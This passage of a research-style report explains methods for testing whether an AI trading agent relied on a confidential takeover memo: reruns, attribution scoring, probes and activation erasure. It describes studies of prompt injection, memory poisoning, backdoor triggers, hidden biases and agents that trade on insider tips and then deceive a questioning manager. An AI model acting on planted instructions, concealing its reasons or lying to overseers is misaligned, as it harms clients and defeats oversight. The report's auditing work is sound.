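| Buy only with control text | 0% | 35% |
| Buy with neither | 38% | 3% |

Runs that buy with either text and runs that buy only with the memo must add up to 62%. Runs that buy with either text and runs that buy only with control text must add up to 35%. It follows that the memo prompts purchases in 27% more of the runs than it deters. The share of runs that buy only with the memo is therefore at least 27%, and the probability of necessity is at least

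(0.62 − 0.35) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 44%

If the memo never deters a purchase, the probability is exactly 44%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". Without this assumption, the probability could be as high as 100%, as in the last column, where every purchase made with the memo depended on it. More runs would not show which column is right, because each run contains either the memo or the control text, never both.

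The 44% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 55% based on 200 runs in each condition. More runs would narrow that interval, but they would not narrow the gap between 44% and 100%.

News of a takeover could also discourage the agent from buying shares in Larkfield. The agent has instructions not to trade on confidential deal material, so in some runs it might notice the memo and not buy shares it would otherwise have bought based on the quarterly results. Holtzman and West found this kind of overcorrection in their stories, and the audits found cues that pushed models in the wrong direction.

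The 76 runs in which the agent read the memo and did not buy may help narrow the range for the probability of necessity. Suppose that in 20 of them the agent gave the memo as its reason for holding back. If those were the only runs in which the memo could have deterred a purchase, it did so in at most 10% of all runs. The agent would then have bought only because of the memo in at most 37% of runs, and the probability of necessity would lie between 44% and 60%. This narrower range depends on the agent having reported its reasons accurately.

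According to Tian and Pearl, US courts have often used a related rule in cases about harmful exposures, holding a defendant responsible if the exposure more than doubles the risk. If nothing else explains the difference, more than doubling the risk puts the probability of necessity above 50%, which meets the "more probable than not" standard. In the Larkfield reruns, the memo multiplies the purchase rate by only 1.77, so it would fail the doubling rule. Failing the rule would not prove that the purchase probably would have happened without the memo, because 44% is only the minimum probability of necessity.

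### Why one purchase can remain undecided

If the memo never deters a purchase, we would expect about 70 of the 124 purchases with the memo to have happened anyway, and about 54 to have depended on it. We can't tell from the purchase rates which group the original order belongs to, so we can only estimate a chance of about 44% that it depended on the memo.

Describing the purchase more specifically may help. So far the investigator has counted orders of any size, but the original order was for 20,000 shares. Suppose the agent ordered at least 20,000 shares in 50 of the runs with the memo and in 5 of the runs with control text. The probability of necessity for an order that large would be at least (0.25 − 0.025) ÷ 0.25, or 90%. The agent might still have bought fewer shares without the memo, but under *Adler* an effect on the terms of a trade can matter even when the trader would have traded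 anyway. The investigator should choose this measure before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough combinations of size, price and timing will eventually find one that makes the memo look decisive.

Another idea is to reuse the same random draws when running the agent again. Software can choose each token by adding a separate random number to each candidate's score and taking the candidate with the highest total. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, records these numbers, changes the prompt and uses the same numbers again. If the firm had recorded the numbers from the original Larkfield run, it could replay that run with control text and see whether the agent bought.

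The result would depend partly on an arbitrary choice, because other ways of drawing tokens with exactly the same probabilities can give different answers for the same run. If the agent made its decision in a single token, "buy" or "pass", the method of adding random numbers would rule out deterrence whenever the memo favoured buying. It would then give 44% again, because of how the software draws tokens rather than any evidence about the memo.

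*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises the further objection that this method favours the token the model originally chose, whatever that token means in the new context. In the paper's example, an agent in a game picks option 2, which means hiding from a bear. In the altered game, option 2 means facing a lion, and the method still makes option 2 more likely. The paper proposes carrying over the meaning of the action, in this case caution, instead of the token. This gives more sensible results, but someone has to decide which meaning to carry over. I don't expect a court to let that decision settle a case, so the result for a single purchase is usually best reported as a range.

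### Finding the step that settled the purchase

An investigator may also want to know when the agent decided to buy. The decision often comes before the final tool call. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent decides to comply in one step and calls the refund tool in the next. Having another language model read the transcript and name the decisive step takes little effort but is unreliable. Shah cites a best accuracy of about 14% on one standard test.

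Shah's tool, released in June 2026, instead changes a step and runs the agent forward many times. It can make five kinds of change: sample the agent's decision again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the earlier history, or switch to another model from that step on. Replacing the memo with control text is the third kind of change. Sampling the decision again gives the agent no new information, so it shows how much the outcome still depended on chance at that step.

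Redrawing one step also redraws every later step. Suppose the Larkfield agent first reads the documents, then writes an assessment that determines whether it will buy, and finally sends the order. If the investigator redraws a trivial step before the assessment, the agent will also write a new assessment and may decide not to buy. The trivial step will then appear to have caused the purchase.

Under Shah's point-of-commitment rule, the decisive step is the last one where redrawing still changes the outcome, with a confidence interval for the effect that excludes zero. If redrawing the assessment often prevents the purchase and redrawing the order almost never does, the agent committed to the purchase during the assessment. With too few runs, the investigator may miss a small remaining chance of a different outcome at a later step and so place the commitment too early.

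The rule shows when an agent made a decision but not what caused it. If every rerun from a point before the agent opened a memo ends in a purchase, the agent may seem to have already decided to buy. But the agent also read the memo in those reruns, and the memo might have stopped it from changing its mind. The investigator would still have to replace the memo to find out whether it did.

So far the evidence for the tool is limited. Shah tested it on small artificial models of a run, with the true cause built in. In a three-step example, the rule correctly identified the middle step. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but does not show that the tool can find the decisive step in a real agent's run. Shah also excludes real tools with side effects, which would include a live brokerage account.

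### Testing thousands of decisions

Hiring and lending agents make the same kind of decision thousands of times, so an investigator can test many cases once or twice each instead of one case hundreds of times. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way as they screened job candidates, loan applications and university applicants.

A language model first read 30 applications for each task and suggested attributes that might affect the decision, such as gender, religion or a formal writing style. For each attribute, another prompt produced two versions of every application tested, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. The model under test then made a decision on each version.

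The pairs were analysed with McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which the model made the same decision twice. If the attribute has no effect, the remaining pairs should split about evenly between those approved only with the attribute and those approved only without it. A clearly uneven split is evidence that the attribute affects the decision. Pairing removes differences between applicants, such as income, that would otherwise add a lot of noise.

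Arcuschin and colleagues also had to correct for the number of attributes they tested, because testing 100 irrelevant attributes at the 5% level produces about five false alarms on average. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. An investigator who removed each of 40 documents in turn to see which had influenced a trade would need a similar correction.

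One loan experiment added a sentence about the applicant's religion to otherwise identical applications. Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in a million. The model cited religion in only 12% of the responses where its decision changed.

The published figures also show why one changed decision proves little. An effect of 3.7 points on 2,500 applications means about 93 more decisions changed in favour of minority religions than against them. If the researchers used the standard form of the test, the reported probability implies roughly 350 decisions changed in total, about 220 in favour and 130 against. The result for an applicant who was refused under one version and approved under the other could easily have changed by chance, so the evidence of bias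 is weak for almost any individual applicant, even though it is strong for the model as a whole.

Arcuschin and colleagues, unlike Shah, checked their method on a real language model. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain attributes, secretly in half the cases. The method found 85% of the secret biases and got the direction right every time. It may miss small effects because the corrections are strict, and it can test only attributes that a person or a model has thought of.

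The Larkfield firm could also use this design if it had the time. It could take several hundred past decisions about other companies, run the agent on each one with and without an invented takeover memo, and measure how often the decision changes. The result would show the agent's general tendency to use such memos, and could be a better starting probability for the Bayesian calculation than a guess.

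### Copies that survive the removal

These experiments assume that the investigator has removed every copy of the information. By the time the Larkfield agent orders shares, the takeover may also appear in its reasoning, in a saved note or in a subagent's summary. If the investigator deletes only the memo, the agent can still use one of these copies, and the memo will seem not to have influenced the order.

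*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) reports tests on conversations built so that messages from other agents led a model to break a rule, for example by switching off backups. In some of them, either of two messages was enough by itself, and the model broke the rule in 99% of these cases. Removing the most influential message reduced the rate only to 81%, but removing the group of messages that Chidichimo's method selected reduced it to 7%. When three messages were interchangeable, removing one made no difference.

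The investigator can restart the agent from a point before the memo entered the context, when the agent had not yet written anything based on it. If the memo has circulated for weeks, the investigator must also find every note and summary that draws on it. A provenance record with the derivation links that Janssen describes would make these much easier to find.

The Larkfield agent may also repeat its search and fetch the memo again, so the investigator has to replace the memo in the folder as well as in the context. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a business-data agent whose software shortened old tool results to save space. When the agent needed a detail that the software had cut, it called the tool again to recover it.

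Removing too much can wrongly suggest that the agent relied on the forbidden information, because almost any decision will change if the agent loses enough of what it knew. Chidichimo also studied records of *Among Us*, a game in which players try to identify hidden impostors. When he removed the information behind correct votes, their rate fell from 92% to 54%. A useful check is to remove the same amount of unrelated text. In his constructed conversations, the rate of violations was 93% with no removals, 88% after removing random messages, and 6% after removing the same number of selected messages.

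### Edits that change too much

An edit can also change more than the forbidden information. Changing an applicant's first name to indicate a different sex may suggest a different age or social class too. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check their altered applications for side effects, and it rejected 42% of the proposed attributes. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so some faulty edits probably got through.

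*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar condition for agents with saved memories, some of which an attacker has planted. The method restores the agent to a checkpoint, rewrites one memory to remove the harmful part, and continues the run with both the original and the rewritten memory, using the same tools and random seed. It keeps a pair of runs only if the rewriting removed the suspected instruction and left the useful content intact. In the paper's airline example, an agent reads five memories before paying for a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent stops leaking the customer's details only when the routine-looking memory is rewritten, which is a good reason to rerun the agent instead of judging documents by appearance.

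The Larkfield memo has the same problem. It might mention Larkfield's market share, which is public, next to the secret offer price. Replacing the whole memo would remove both, so if the agent relied on the market share, the purchase rate would fall even though the agent had not used the secret. To avoid this, the investigator could keep the public facts in the control text and replace only the price, the date and the bidder's plan.

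### Models that do not replay exactly

Commercial models' outputs can vary even at temperature zero, so Shah reports an action-match rate, the share of steps at which the replayed model takes the same action as the original. Comparing purchase rates does not require exact replay, because the experiment already allows for random variation. It matters more that both conditions use the same model in the same period. If the investigator ran all the memo trials on Monday and the control trials on Friday, an unannounced update on Wednesday could produce a difference or hide one. Alternating the two conditions avoids this. Repeating one condition at the end, as Blandfort and colleagues did with their version without a cue, shows how much the rates drift.

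The investigator can't run these tests on the model that made the purchase if the provider has already withdrawn it. The investigator can test its successor, but a newer model may follow the instruction about confidential material much better or react to the memo differently, so the result would be weak evidence about the original decision.

### Information in the model's weights

The hardest information to remove is what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, gave three leading models puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. They deleted an example that seemed essential, often the only one containing a word needed for an answer, and told the models to abstain if they lacked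 information. The models rarely abstained and often still answered correctly. They may have remembered the published puzzles, known something of the languages, or inferred the missing word from the other examples. An unchanged answer after a deletion does not prove that the model never used the deleted fact, because it may have had the same fact from another source.

An investigator can hide the names and dates that would let a model connect a case with what it remembers, since nobody can simply delete a document from the model's weights. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a trading benchmark called KTD-FIN. Its agents trade shares in 300 large Chinese companies using past prices, which the models may have seen in training. The software can hide the names, the dates, both or neither. It replaces each hidden name with a label such as "asset_0006" and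 each hidden date with a day number. It uses the same labels in every tool result, so the agent never sees the hidden names or dates.

To check whether the masking worked, the researchers gave the masked data to ten leading models and asked them to identify the companies and dates. Each model's first guess at the company was right at most 3% of the time. Each model both included the company in its top five guesses and came within seven trading days of the date in at most 1.5% of cases.

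In the clearest test, the model Step-3.5-Flash received only the names of the shares and the state of its account, with no prices. It traded when the names were real, with a median return of −0.16%, but kept all its money in cash when they were masked. Since the names were the only information about the shares, the trades must have come from what the model associated with them. When the model could look up prices, hiding the names and dates changed its stated reasons from remarks about leading brands to rankings of recent returns. Its median return hardly changed, from −2.11% with real names and dates to −1.83% without them. Zhu and colleagues ran the full comparison only on this model, so other models may depend more or less on their memory.

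Masking removes permitted knowledge along with forbidden knowledge. A trading agent may be allowed to remember that a company makes a famous liquor, but hiding the company's name removes that knowledge too. If the agent then behaves differently, it was using something it associated with the name, but not necessarily the forbidden fact.

This would matter for Larkfield if the firm had trained its agent on the banking department's files. The investigator could rename Larkfield, change the dates and see whether the agent bought less often. Larkfield would be harder to disguise in quarterly results than in share prices, because the results describe its products, factories and customers. A model trained on information about the industry might identify the company from a few of those details, and if the investigator removed them all, the agent would have little left to base a decision on.

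## Tracing a decision to its sources with attribution and internal tests

A regulator investigating the Larkfield purchase wants to know about one order, but the 400 reruns are different runs from the one that produced it. Many end without an order, and probably none contains the page of reasoning the agent wrote that day. Attribution methods instead analyze the recorded run. They keep the agent's reasoning and the order it placed fixed, and score each part of the context by how much it contributed to them.

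A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow its context, including text it has already produced, so an investigator can feed the recorded context and order back through the model to see how probable the order was, then change the context and measure again. Scoring an order that would appear once in 5,000 reruns takes no more work than scoring a common one, and the agent can't start new searches. But the method compares the real run with one that did not happen, so it can't remove the uncertainty about whether this purchase depended on the memo.

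### Leaving out one document at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out scoring. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define a document's score as

score = log P(action | full context) − log P(action | context without the document)

A score of 0 means removing the document makes no difference, and 0.69 means removing it halves the probability of the action. A negative score means the document made the action less likely. The model has to process the full text once, then once more with each document removed, so the four Larkfield documents need five passes. An agent's log may contain hundreds of parts, and scoring every sentence can take far more computation than producing the original answer.

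Liu, Kandpal and Raffel speed this up in several ways. They reuse the computation for text before the removed part, which roughly halves the work. They score whole paragraphs first, then score single sentences only in the paragraphs that matter. They also use a small model from the same family in place of the large one. On questions with supporting documents, models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave scores that correlated strongly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. Combining the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster.

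In the Larkfield case, how to interpret the memo's score depends on what the investigator scores. The purchase rates in the table come from the reruns, and the other figures are invented.

| Scored text | Probability with the memo | Probability without it | Memo's score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any purchase, with whatever reasoning leads to it | 62% | 35% | 0.57 |
| The recorded order, with the recorded reasoning left in place | 97% | 95% | 0.02 |
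| The exact page of reasoning plus the order | e^−410 | e^−418 | 8 |

The first score is the useful one. It also gives the minimum probability of necessity, since 1 − e^−0.57 is about 44%, which matches the reruns. But a single pass cannot compute this score when the agent reasons first, because an enormous number of different chains of reasoning could end in a purchase. The investigator would have to estimate it by sampling, which means doing the reruns anyway.

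The second score is close to zero because the page of reasoning already recommends buying. If the memo shaped that page, its influence remains after the investigator deletes the memo. The third score avoids this problem, but it measures the memo's effect on the exact text, not only on the recommendation. The exact page is about 3,000 times more likely with the memo than without it, and some of that difference could come from trivial choices of wording. A high third score therefore would not show that the agent would have decided against buying without the memo, and the low second score does not rule out that the agent relied on it.

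Scoring one sentence of the reasoning at a time may be more informative. Suppose the agent wrote that "the position should pay off within two weeks", and the memo scored highly for that sentence while the quarterly results and the analysts' notes scored near zero. The investigator could then point to a specific claim that probably came from the secret announcement date.

### Random removals and gradients

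Like deleting the memo alone, leave-one-out scoring misses information that survives in a copy. If a subagent's summary repeats the offer price, the memo and the summary may both score zero. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, handle this better by removing many parts at once. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make a number of altered contexts, leaving out each part at random with a probability of one half.
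3. Compute the probability p of the recorded response under each altered context, and convert it to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which parts were present, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The weight of each part is its score.

Suppose that either the memo or the summary is enough to raise the log-odds of the order from −2 to 2, or from about 12% to 88%. The memo then raises the log-odds by 4 in the half of the altered contexts where the summary is missing, and has no effect in the other half. The fitted weight is therefore about 2 for each document, before the penalty shrinks it slightly, whereas leave-one-out scoring gives zero for both. With five interchangeable copies, though, each one matters only when the other four are missing, and its weight falls to about 0.25. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear equation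 to predict poorly in such cases, and suggest setting aside a few altered contexts to test its predictions.

Usually only a few sentences in the context affect a given statement, so the method needs few removals. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This still takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the response, though the passes can run in parallel. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of tasks, using two small open models, and it consistently matched or beat the alternatives. When the model followed a malicious instruction planted in the context, the method ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time. But planted instructions are unusually easy to find, and a memo that tips the agent toward a decision it was already inclined to make would be harder to pick out.

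Gradient saliency needs much less computation. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient gives the rate at which the log-probability of the order changes with each of those numbers. Adding up the absolute values of these rates gives a score for the token, and adding up the scores of a document's tokens gives a score for the document. One forward and one backward pass through the model score the whole context, but the investigator needs the model's weights.

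Saliency scores measure sensitivity to slight changes in the input, so they can miss the effect of removing a whole memo. Suppose the agent has a 99% probability of buying with the memo and 64% without it. For a yes-or-no choice, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability of the option not taken, here 1%. The memo could then have a tiny saliency score even though removing it would prevent about a third of the purchases. Adding up gradient sizes also discards the direction of the effect, so a memo that made the agent more cautious could score as high as one that encouraged it to buy.

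In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted attribution to agents by revealing the log one step at a time and recording how much each step raised the probability of the final action. They then scored the sentences within the most important steps. In one of their eight cases, a family finance assistant recommended a $1,000 chair despite instructions to be extremely frugal. The highest-scoring step was an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. That explanation is plausible, but eight cases that the researchers built themselves are too few to show how reliable the method is.

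The table compares the methods for a log with 40 parts.

| Method | Access needed | Passes through the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a supplied text | 41 | Scores duplicated information near zero |
| ContextCite | Probability of a supplied text | Often 32 to 64 | Less reliable with many copies |
| Revealing steps in order | Probability of a supplied text | About 40 | Credits the first of two similar documents |
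| Gradient saliency | The model's weights | 1 forward, 1 backward | Measures small changes, not removal |

### Different questions about the same order

A single score for the whole order also doesn't show which source influenced each part of it. The quarterly results might explain why the Larkfield agent bought, while the memo might explain why it bought 20,000 shares or set a certain price limit. The memo's influence on those details could still matter under *Adler*.

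*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this problem, with 1,396 questions about the actions of simulated customer-service and office agents. Each question has one correct source in the log. In one example, an airline agent cancels a booking. The correct source for "Which policy governed this action?" is a rule in the agent's instructions, while the source for "Where did this booking number come from?" is the customer's first message. A method that returns the same most important step for both questions must get at least one wrong.

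Their own method adapts gradient saliency to find which parts of the log most affect the preference between two actions. For a question about the booking number, these are the recorded action and an alternative that does not commit to that number. The method then gives more weight to text related to the question. The calculation runs on small open models with 2 or 3 billion parameters, so it needs no access to the model that acted.

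With the Granite model, this method ranked the correct source first for 57% of questions, compared with 38% for ContextCite and 32% for leave-one-out scoring. The results with SmolLM were similar. With Qwen, leave-one-out scoring did best at 45%, compared with 38% for the new method, although the new method more often had the correct source in its top three. The older methods were at a disadvantage because they score the whole action and do not take the question as input. They also ran on the small models, so these figures do not show how well they would work on the model that acted.

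The full system combines the three small models and uses a slightly larger one to choose when they disagree. On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, it found the correct source 64.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 61.2% to 67.8%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the commercial models that read the log and answered directly, was correct 60.4% of the time (57.3% to 63.6%). The intervals overlap, and newer models may do better. Accuracy also differed widely between types of question.

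| Question | Small-model system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to the unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The second row matters most for Larkfield, because an investigator would want to trace the price limit or the number of shares. The system did badly on these questions, and in 73% of its errors it chose a later step that only repeated the value. In one case, the agent found a postcode in an old order at step 12 and used it at step 17, and the system named step 17. In the Larkfield log, the system might similarly name an innocent-looking note instead of the memo from which the agent copied the figure. A provenance record with derivation links would show the source of a value more directly.

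Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their method traces the visible history of an action, not the model's internal computation. This limits what the 64.5% shows. An AI model proposed the correct answers and people checked them by reading the logs, so a method scores well by finding the step that a careful reader would name. For Larkfield, a careful reader who trusted the page of reasoning would name the quarterly results.

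One of their side experiments supports the same conclusion. They used a second set of runs, by the open model Qwen3.5-9B, to compare the small models with the model that had acted. Some of the small models ranked the sources better than Qwen3.5-9B did, even though they were worse at reproducing its actions. If the task depended on what had influenced the acting model, we would expect that model to have an advantage. The result makes more sense if the task mostly tests how well a method follows the events in the log, which is useful to an auditor but doesn't prove reliance.

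### Causes many steps back

Agents' logs are often much longer than the four documents in the Larkfield case. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presents 1,351 annotated runs, some with almost 100 steps. The runs include ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals, and each run has one step marked as the main cause. In one run, an instruction saved in the agent's memory leads it to disclose banking records several steps later.

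Leave-one-out scoring ranked the main cause first in 53.7% of runs, compared with 36.9% for revealing the steps in order, as Qian and colleagues do. The second method was much better for ordinary actions (62% against 37%) but much worse for refusals (15% against 70%). An investigator who used only one of them could get a misleading picture.

For unsafe actions, leave-one-out scoring found the main cause 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 37% of the time when other steps came between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the steps in between offer competing explanations. Those steps may also carry forward information from the cause, as the Larkfield agent's reasoning could, so that removing the original step changes little. The Larkfield case is in the harder group because at least that page comes between the memo and the order. As in the previous test, the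 marked causes are judgements from reading the log, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

### Probes and the difference between encoding and use

Someone with the model's weights can also examine the computation between the memo and the order. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from these numbers. An investigator could collect the activations from just before the agent decides, in the 200 runs with the memo and the 200 with control text, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart.

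If the probe succeeds on runs it was not trained on, information about the takeover was probably still present in the model at that point. The log can't show this, because it records only that the memo entered the context. But later layers may not use the information, so the legal distinction between possession and use applies here too. A probe gives evidence of possession, and perhaps of something like awareness, but not of use.

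Probes can also succeed for the wrong reasons. The Larkfield probe might detect the word "confidential" or the memo's layout. A flexible probe can also learn patterns of its own, so high accuracy alone can look like stronger evidence than it is. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes an experiment by Voita and Titov in which a probe was 97.5% accurate on a real grammatical property and 91.9% accurate on labels randomly assigned to words.

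A probe is more useful when the log does not show whether the model had the forbidden information. For example, a lender might delete the applicant's sex from every form, and a probe could show that the model still infers it from the first name. The lender would still have to find out whether the inferred sex affects any decisions.

### Erasing information from the model

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed testing use by removing the information that a probe finds. A linear probe defines a direction in the space of activations. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction, the method replaces h with

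h′ = h − (h·w ÷ w·w) w

This sets the component of h along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers then train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. They run the rest of the model on the altered activations and check whether its behaviour changes.

They applied this to BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the words around it. Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing. Yet BERT still predicted words with about 94% accuracy after this information was removed, so it apparently did not need the information at that point. Removing broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%. Across the six properties they tested, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how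 much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish much about the general relationship.

Any change to a model's activations can damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues added a control that removes the same number of random directions. For broad parts of speech, removing random directions lowered accuracy only to 90%. In a second control, they gave the model the correct part of speech again and retrained its final stage to see whether accuracy recovered. If it did, the loss of that property probably caused the drop.

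The original erasure method was crude, removing up to 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space to erase information about grammatical relations between words. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activations and those of all the others. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

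| Information removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those results are not evidence that BERT used the information. With mean projection, targeted removal did more damage in every case, and random removal did almost nothing. LEACE, which mathematically guarantees that no linear probe can recover the property, passed the same check.

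The repaired results still support the claim that BERT uses grammatical information, but the effect is much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered performance by 85 points with the original method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. An expert witness who reported the first number would have greatly exaggerated the model's reliance on this information. The two better methods still differ by about a factor of two, so I would not put much weight on the exact size of such an effect.

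### Patching information in from another run

Activation patching tests whether information is enough to change a model's behavior, while erasure tests whether the behavior depends on it. The investigator runs the Larkfield agent once with the memo and saves some of its activations, then runs it with control text and overwrites the matching activations with the saved ones. If the agent becomes more likely to buy, the copied activations contain something that promotes buying.

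Suppose patching raises the purchase rate with control text from 35% to 55%. That is 20 of the 27 points that separate the two original conditions, so the patched activations would account for about three quarters of the memo's effect. But they might also carry information besides the takeover news, such as the memo's cautious tone or length. Copying only the part along the probe's direction helps separate the news from these other features. The investigator also has to choose a layer and a position in the text, and patching in the wrong place may have no effect.

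*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily an internal test can target the wrong part of a model. The study examined how BERT chooses between "goes" and "go" after a singular or plural subject. BERT used one set of directions to represent number in nouns and a different set in verbs, and most of the information travelled between them indirectly, through other words in the sentence. An agent might likewise represent a takeover one way where it reads the memo and another way where it writes the order. Erasing only one of these representations at the wrong stage could then miss the takeover's effect on the decision.

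*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, accepts probes for checking whether a model encodes sensitive information and for suggesting what to test next, but rejects them as evidence that the model uses the information. It recommends erasure or patching for that, and warns that neither result of an erasure test is conclusive. Behaviour can change because the erasure damaged something else, and it can stay the same because the information survives elsewhere or the model reaches the same output by another route.

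This standard is sensible, and probes can still be useful under it as a first filter. Barez and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to behave badly when the input contained a certain trigger. A simple probe separated triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. A firm could use a similar probe to pick out suspicious trades for closer investigation, because a filter doesn't need to explain why a trade happened.

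### When attribution and reruns disagree

Attribution and ablation must agree if the investigator uses the same model and the same control text for both, scores the whole decision to buy, and holds no later reasoning fixed. The leave-one-out score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two purchase rates, and any remaining difference is sampling error. In practice, at least one of these conditions usually fails.

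The memo can also affect the probability of an action without changing the action. Suppose it raises the probability that the agent's next token is "buy" rather than "pass" from 73% to 95%. The memo would have a clearly positive attribution score. But with the temperature set to zero, the agent picks the more likely token, so it buys with or without the memo. The score correctly reflects that the memo pushed towards buying, and the rerun correctly shows that the purchase did not depend on the memo.

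A small proxy model may follow instructions less well than the agent that placed the order, which adds another source of error. If the agent obeyed the ban on confidential material but the proxy would not have, the proxy's scores could make the memo look decisive when it wasn't. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found the close match between small and large models on ordinary questions about documents, where the models were free to use everything in the context.

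Internal tests can also produce false positives and false negatives. An erasure that also removes what the agent knows about share prices in general could stop the purchase even if the takeover news played no part. But if the news is also encoded in directions that the investigator didn't erase, the purchase rate may hardly change. Barez and colleagues add that gradient scores can highlight inputs that the model is insensitive to, and that attribution methods can disagree substantially on the same input.

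A well-run ablation should normally outweigh an attribution score as evidence of whether the memo changed what the agent did, because it measures the action itself. Attribution is better for deciding what to ablate. Testing each of 40 documents in the context with 200 runs would take 8,000 runs plus the controls, while a quick ranking could reduce the list to the five most likely candidates. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's tests, a small model could discard half of the sources and keep about 90% of the important ones. Since a ranking can miss an important source, the memo is worth testing by ablation even if it ranks low.

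If the memo has a low attribution score but replacing it sharply reduces purchases, it probably influenced the decision through the agent's reasoning or notes. If the memo has a high score but replacing it changes nothing, the investigator should check whether another document contains the same news and whether the score came from a proxy.

### Working through an API

Many firms use a commercial model only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts text and returns text. They therefore cannot use gradients, probes, erasure or patching on the model that acted. They also cannot use leave-one-out scoring or ContextCite in their usual form unless the provider returns the probability of text the customer supplies.

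The firm can still estimate probabilities by running the agent many times on each altered context and counting how often it buys. This makes ContextCite expensive, since 32 random removals with 50 runs each require 1,600 runs, four times as many as the direct test of the memo. If the investigator already suspects one document, the direct test is the better use of the money.

Proxies are an alternative that needs little computing power. The system of Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues took about seven seconds per question on a single graphics processor. It can run on the firm's own machines, which matters when the log contains a client's takeover plans. The firm could use it to find where the memo's figures reappear in a long log, then confirm the important steps with reruns through the API. The firm should describe the proxy's ranking as a lead, not as a measurement of the agent.

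Only the provider of a closed model, or someone it gives the weights to, can run the internal tests. A firm or regulator could request these tests in a serious case. The provider would need the exact model version and the full context, including the memo, so the firm would first have to get its client's permission to share the secret with another company.

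## Whether the agent's stated reasons show what it used

The firm already has the Larkfield agent's page of reasoning, which it can examine without rerunning the agent or having the model's weights. But a model may leave out a reason that affected its decision or give one that didn't. The agent may therefore have used the memo even though the page never mentions it. If the agent had written that the coming takeover made the shares a bargain, that wouldn't prove it used the memo either, though an investigator would probably take it as proof.

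### Why written reasoning can be good evidence

Before bad news about his company came out, Richard Smith left a colleague a voicemail explaining why he was going to short its shares. A chain of thought resembles that message in that the model writes it before acting, and usually not for an investigator. The model's later steps also build on it.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested open models such as Llama 3.1 70B in a simulated insider-trading task. The models managed a firm's portfolio and received a public recommendation to hold a share and a private tip about a merger. Some instructions told the models to put profit first, but none told them to trade on the tip or hide it. Working alone, the models traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of all runs, or nearly nine in ten of those with such a trade, they also left the tip out of their report and kept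 up the deception when a manager questioned them. Teams of agents traded on the tip about twice as often.

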